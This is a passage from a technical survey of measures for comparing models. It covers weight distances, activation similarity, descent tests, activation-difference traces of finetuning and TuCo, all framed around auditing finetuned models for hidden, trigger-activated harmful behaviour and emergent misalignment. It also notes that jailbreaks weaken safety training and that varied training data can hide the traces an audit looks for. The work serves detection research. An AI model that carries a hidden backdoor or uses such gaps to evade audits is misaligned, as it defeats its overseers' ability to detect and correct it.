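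Conversely, Klabunde and colleagues note that if two models' outputs differ, their activations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer accounts for the whole difference. The toy model with the hidden harmful unit is such an exception. When the trigger is present, that unit has an activation of 0.5 in both the hiding model and the control, and only the output weight v differs. Comparing the unit's activations would therefore miss the behaviour even on a prompt that contains the trigger.

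Similar outputs do not imply similar weights. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (Konda, 2026) trained 50 small transformers, each with about 500,000 parameters and a different random start, to sort elliptic curves (equations studied in number theory) into two classes using 128 numbers computed from each curve. Pairs of these networks agreed on 99.2% of the test curves on average, and every pair agreed on at least 98.8%.

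Konda then interpolated linearly between the weights of all 1,225 pairs of networks and defined the barrier as 1 minus the lowest accuracy along the line. The barriers ranged from 0.18 to 0.89, with a mean of 0.556. The lowest accuracy therefore averaged about 44%, no better than guessing between two classes. Konda did not match the networks' units first, so differences in unit order may account for much of the drop.

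The agreement is also less striking when corrected for accuracy. The networks were wrong on about 0.9% of curves, so two networks could disagree on at most about 1.8%, and they disagreed on 0.8%. They shared only about half of their errors. Easy test cases probably also raised the agreement, since 60% of the test curves had an exact duplicate in the training data. However, the network that Konda studied most closely was still 98.9% accurate on curves with no close relative in the training data.

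A linear formula applied to each network's final activations predicted a quantity closely tied to the class, with an average R² of 0.94. The independently trained networks had learned similar functions and contained at least partly similar internal information, although their parameters were far apart.

### Tests of descent

An auditor needs the original model to compute a weight difference, but may not know which model that is. According to *modelDNA* (2026), over 60% of the models on the sharing site Hugging Face have no documented parent model.

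Raw distances are an unreliable guide to ancestry because some related models lie farther apart than unrelated ones. Zhu and colleagues, whose independence tests compared the order of hidden units, also found a way to use Euclidean distance. They shuffle one model's units 99 times and measure its distance to the other model after each shuffle. If the two models were independent, each of the 100 distances, including the original, would be equally likely to be the smallest, so the original would have a 1% chance of being the smallest. The shuffled copies serve as controls, much like the control model an auditor uses to judge whether a finetuning distance is small.

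Distance between outputs failed to identify which models descend from Llama 2. CodeLlama does, but its next-token predictions differ more from Llama 2's than do those of the original Llama and Amber, which were both trained independently of Llama 2.

In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) avoid the problem of unit order by multiplying, in each block of layers, the matrix that maps into the hidden units by the matrix that maps out of them. Reordering the units, or scaling one matrix up and the other down to match, leaves this product unchanged. They then remove a pattern that all trained networks of this type share and average the cosines between the two models' remaining patterns.

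Thakur and Khoury's similarity score averaged 0.98 for finetuned copies of small language models. Students trained from scratch to imitate a model's outputs scored 0.002, about the same as unrelated models. Llama 2's official chat version scored 0.995 and CodeLlama 0.336, while seven unrelated models with the same architecture scored below 0.001. When Thakur and Khoury shuffled the hidden units of four public finetunes, the ordinary cosine between weights fell by about 95%, but their score did not change.

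The score is symmetric, so it cannot show which of two models came first. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) proposes inferring the order from the probabilities the models assign to given replies, without access to the weights.

Descent tests, which check whether one model was derived from another, help an auditor find the original model, which several other methods require. They do not detect hidden behaviour. A model with hidden behaviour and a harmless control can have the same parent, and a student model trained from scratch could copy a bad behaviour without inheriting any weights.

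### Traces of finetuning on unrelated text

A finetuned model has the same neurons as the original, so a researcher can subtract one model's activations from the other's. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) did this on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. At a middle layer, they averaged the difference across the samples at each of the first five tokens. They then translated each average into related words, or added it to the finetuned model's activations while the model generated text.

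The tests covered 33 finetuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts or a secret word for a guessing game. Others had become misaligned after training on bad advice, or had picked up a preference for cats from lists of numbers. Of the 20 words most strongly linked to the difference, between 20% and 80% were relevant to the finetuning, even though the web text was unrelated to it. For a model trained on risky financial advice, these words included "stocks" and "investing".

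The researchers gave these activation results to an AI agent based on GPT-5, which could also send five prompts to both the original and the finetuned model. The agent identified the general aim of the finetuning in 91% of the models. An agent without the activation results did so in 39%, even with 50 prompts.

Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example concerns baking, a model can lower its error by leaning towards baking all the time. In support of this, replacing the finetuned model's activations along the trace with those of the original model raised the error on the finetuning data in all three models tested and lowered it on ordinary text in two of them.

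If finetuning shifts a model's activations in the same way on every text, CKA would miss the shift, because it subtracts each neuron's average activation before comparing the models. Procrustes distance without that subtraction would detect the shift, but it is a single number and wouldn't show what the finetuning data was about.

The trace faded when the researchers made the training data more varied by adding web text to 40,000 examples about false facts. Adding 4,000 web samples weakened the trace considerably, and with 40,000 the agents could no longer reliably identify the subject. One of the three models also learned the false facts less well once the researchers added web text. Broad training for chat left little or no trace.

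This method comes closer than the others to finding a hidden behaviour without its trigger, because it needs neither the right prompt nor a guess about what to look for. However, none of the 33 models hid a harmful behaviour behind a trigger. Commercial developers also train on broad mixtures of data, and a behaviour learned from a small part of such a mixture might leave nothing for the method to detect. The results also suggest that narrowly trained model organisms may make other detection methods look better than they would be in practice.

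### Shared directions in misaligned models

Two other studies support Soligo and colleagues' finding that finetunes on different subjects converge on similar internal directions. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) compared three versions of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, finetuned respectively on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. After he removed a component common to all three, their activation shifts scored 0.90 on an index of shared direction, compared with 0.11 for matched random adapters. Zhang and colleagues also found that narrow finetuning shifted activations in overlapping directions on training prompts and on unrelated evaluation prompts.

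Nadaf traced the pattern back to the model before finetuning. He ran it on identical replies, preceded by instructions that described the speaker as either reckless or careful, and recorded how the activations differed. The resulting directions overlapped strongly across four subjects. Removing them from the activations throughout finetuning reduced broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had almost no effect. But the model also failed to learn the narrow bad advice, so removing these directions may have prevented it from playing any bad character. Adding them to the original model's activations made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

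These similar activation shifts do not show that the weight differences are similar. When Nadaf projected the directions onto one finetune's weight difference in a simple way, they accounted for only 0.3% of its squared length, and subtracting that part did not reduce misalignment.

The original Qwen model gave no misaligned answers in 400 attempts, yet it already contained directions that could produce them. This is further reason for auditors not to assume that a model without a hidden behaviour is far from showing it.

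### Finetuning's share of a single reply

Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, measure how much finetuning contributes to a model's response to one prompt. At each layer, they feed the finetuned model's current activations into both the original layer and the finetuned one. P is the original layer's output, and F is the finetuned layer's output minus P. They add up each quantity over all the layers at the last token of the prompt, and calculate

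TuCo = ‖sum of F‖ / (‖sum of P‖ + ‖sum of F‖).

If the sum for P has length 30 and the sum for F has length 10, TuCo is 0.25. TuCo adds the vectors before taking their length, so changes that cancel between layers do not count.

TuCo was lower on web text than on chat prompts, as expected for models finetuned to chat. Three kinds of attack meant to get models to answer harmful requests lowered TuCo in all seven models tested, and TuCo was lower when an attack succeeded than when it failed. Nuti and colleagues take this as a sign that the attacks work partly by weakening the effect of safety training.

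An auditor could use TuCo to choose which replies to read first, but it is unclear whether to start with the highest or the lowest values. A trigger planted during finetuning might raise TuCo, while a trigger that switches off safety training might lower it. As with output distances, this method can find a trigger only if the prompts include it.

### The measures side by side

In this table, "metric" refers to the parameter vectors of two models, and a pseudo-metric can be zero between different ones.

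| Measure | What it compares | What it ignores | Metric? | Needs prompts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean (Frobenius) distance | All weights | Whether the change is concentrated or spread out | Yes | No |
| Largest-entry norm | The biggest change to one weight | How many other weights moved | Yes | No |
| Spectral norm | The greatest effect on one matrix's output | Effects in weaker directions | Yes, for one matrix | No |
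| Relative norm | Change as a share of original size | The overall scale of the weights | No | No |
| Layer-product distance | Relative changes, compounded over layers | The scale of whole matrices | No | No |
| Modular norm | The largest weighted layer change | Smaller changes in other layers | Yes | No |
| Minimum over reorderings | Weights after matching units | The order of units | Pseudo-metric | No |
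| Path distance | Products of weights along each path | Scaling between layers | Pseudo-metric | No |
| Hamming distance | Which weights changed | The size of each change | Yes | No |
| Rank of the weight difference | Independent directions of change | The size of each change | Yes, for one matrix | No |
| Bits, examples or compute | The resources that training used | Where the weights ended up | No | Training data |
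| KL divergence | Output probabilities | How the model computes them | No | Yes |
| Total variation, Hellinger, root of Jensen–Shannon | Output probabilities | How the model computes them | Pseudo-metric | Yes |
| Fisher length | The estimated effect of a small weight change on outputs | Directions with no effect on the chosen prompts | No, it varies with the starting model | Yes |
| Disagreement rate | Most likely answers | Confidence | Pseudo-metric | Yes |
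| Procrustes distance | Activations | Rotations and reflections | Pseudo-metric | Yes |
| CKA | Activations | Rotations, overall scale and constant shifts | No | Yes |
| Representational similarity analysis | Similarities between pairs of inputs | Overall scale, and more depending on the version | No | Yes |
| Cosine of weight differences | Directions of change | Lengths | No | No |
| Loss barrier | Error on the line between two models | The length of the line | No | Yes |
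| Descent tests | Signs of shared ancestry | Behaviour | No | Some versions |
| Average activation difference | The typical shift in activations | Shifts that cancel across texts | Pseudo-metric, if measured by length | Any text |
| TuCo | Finetuning's share of one response | Changes that cancel between layers | No | Yes |
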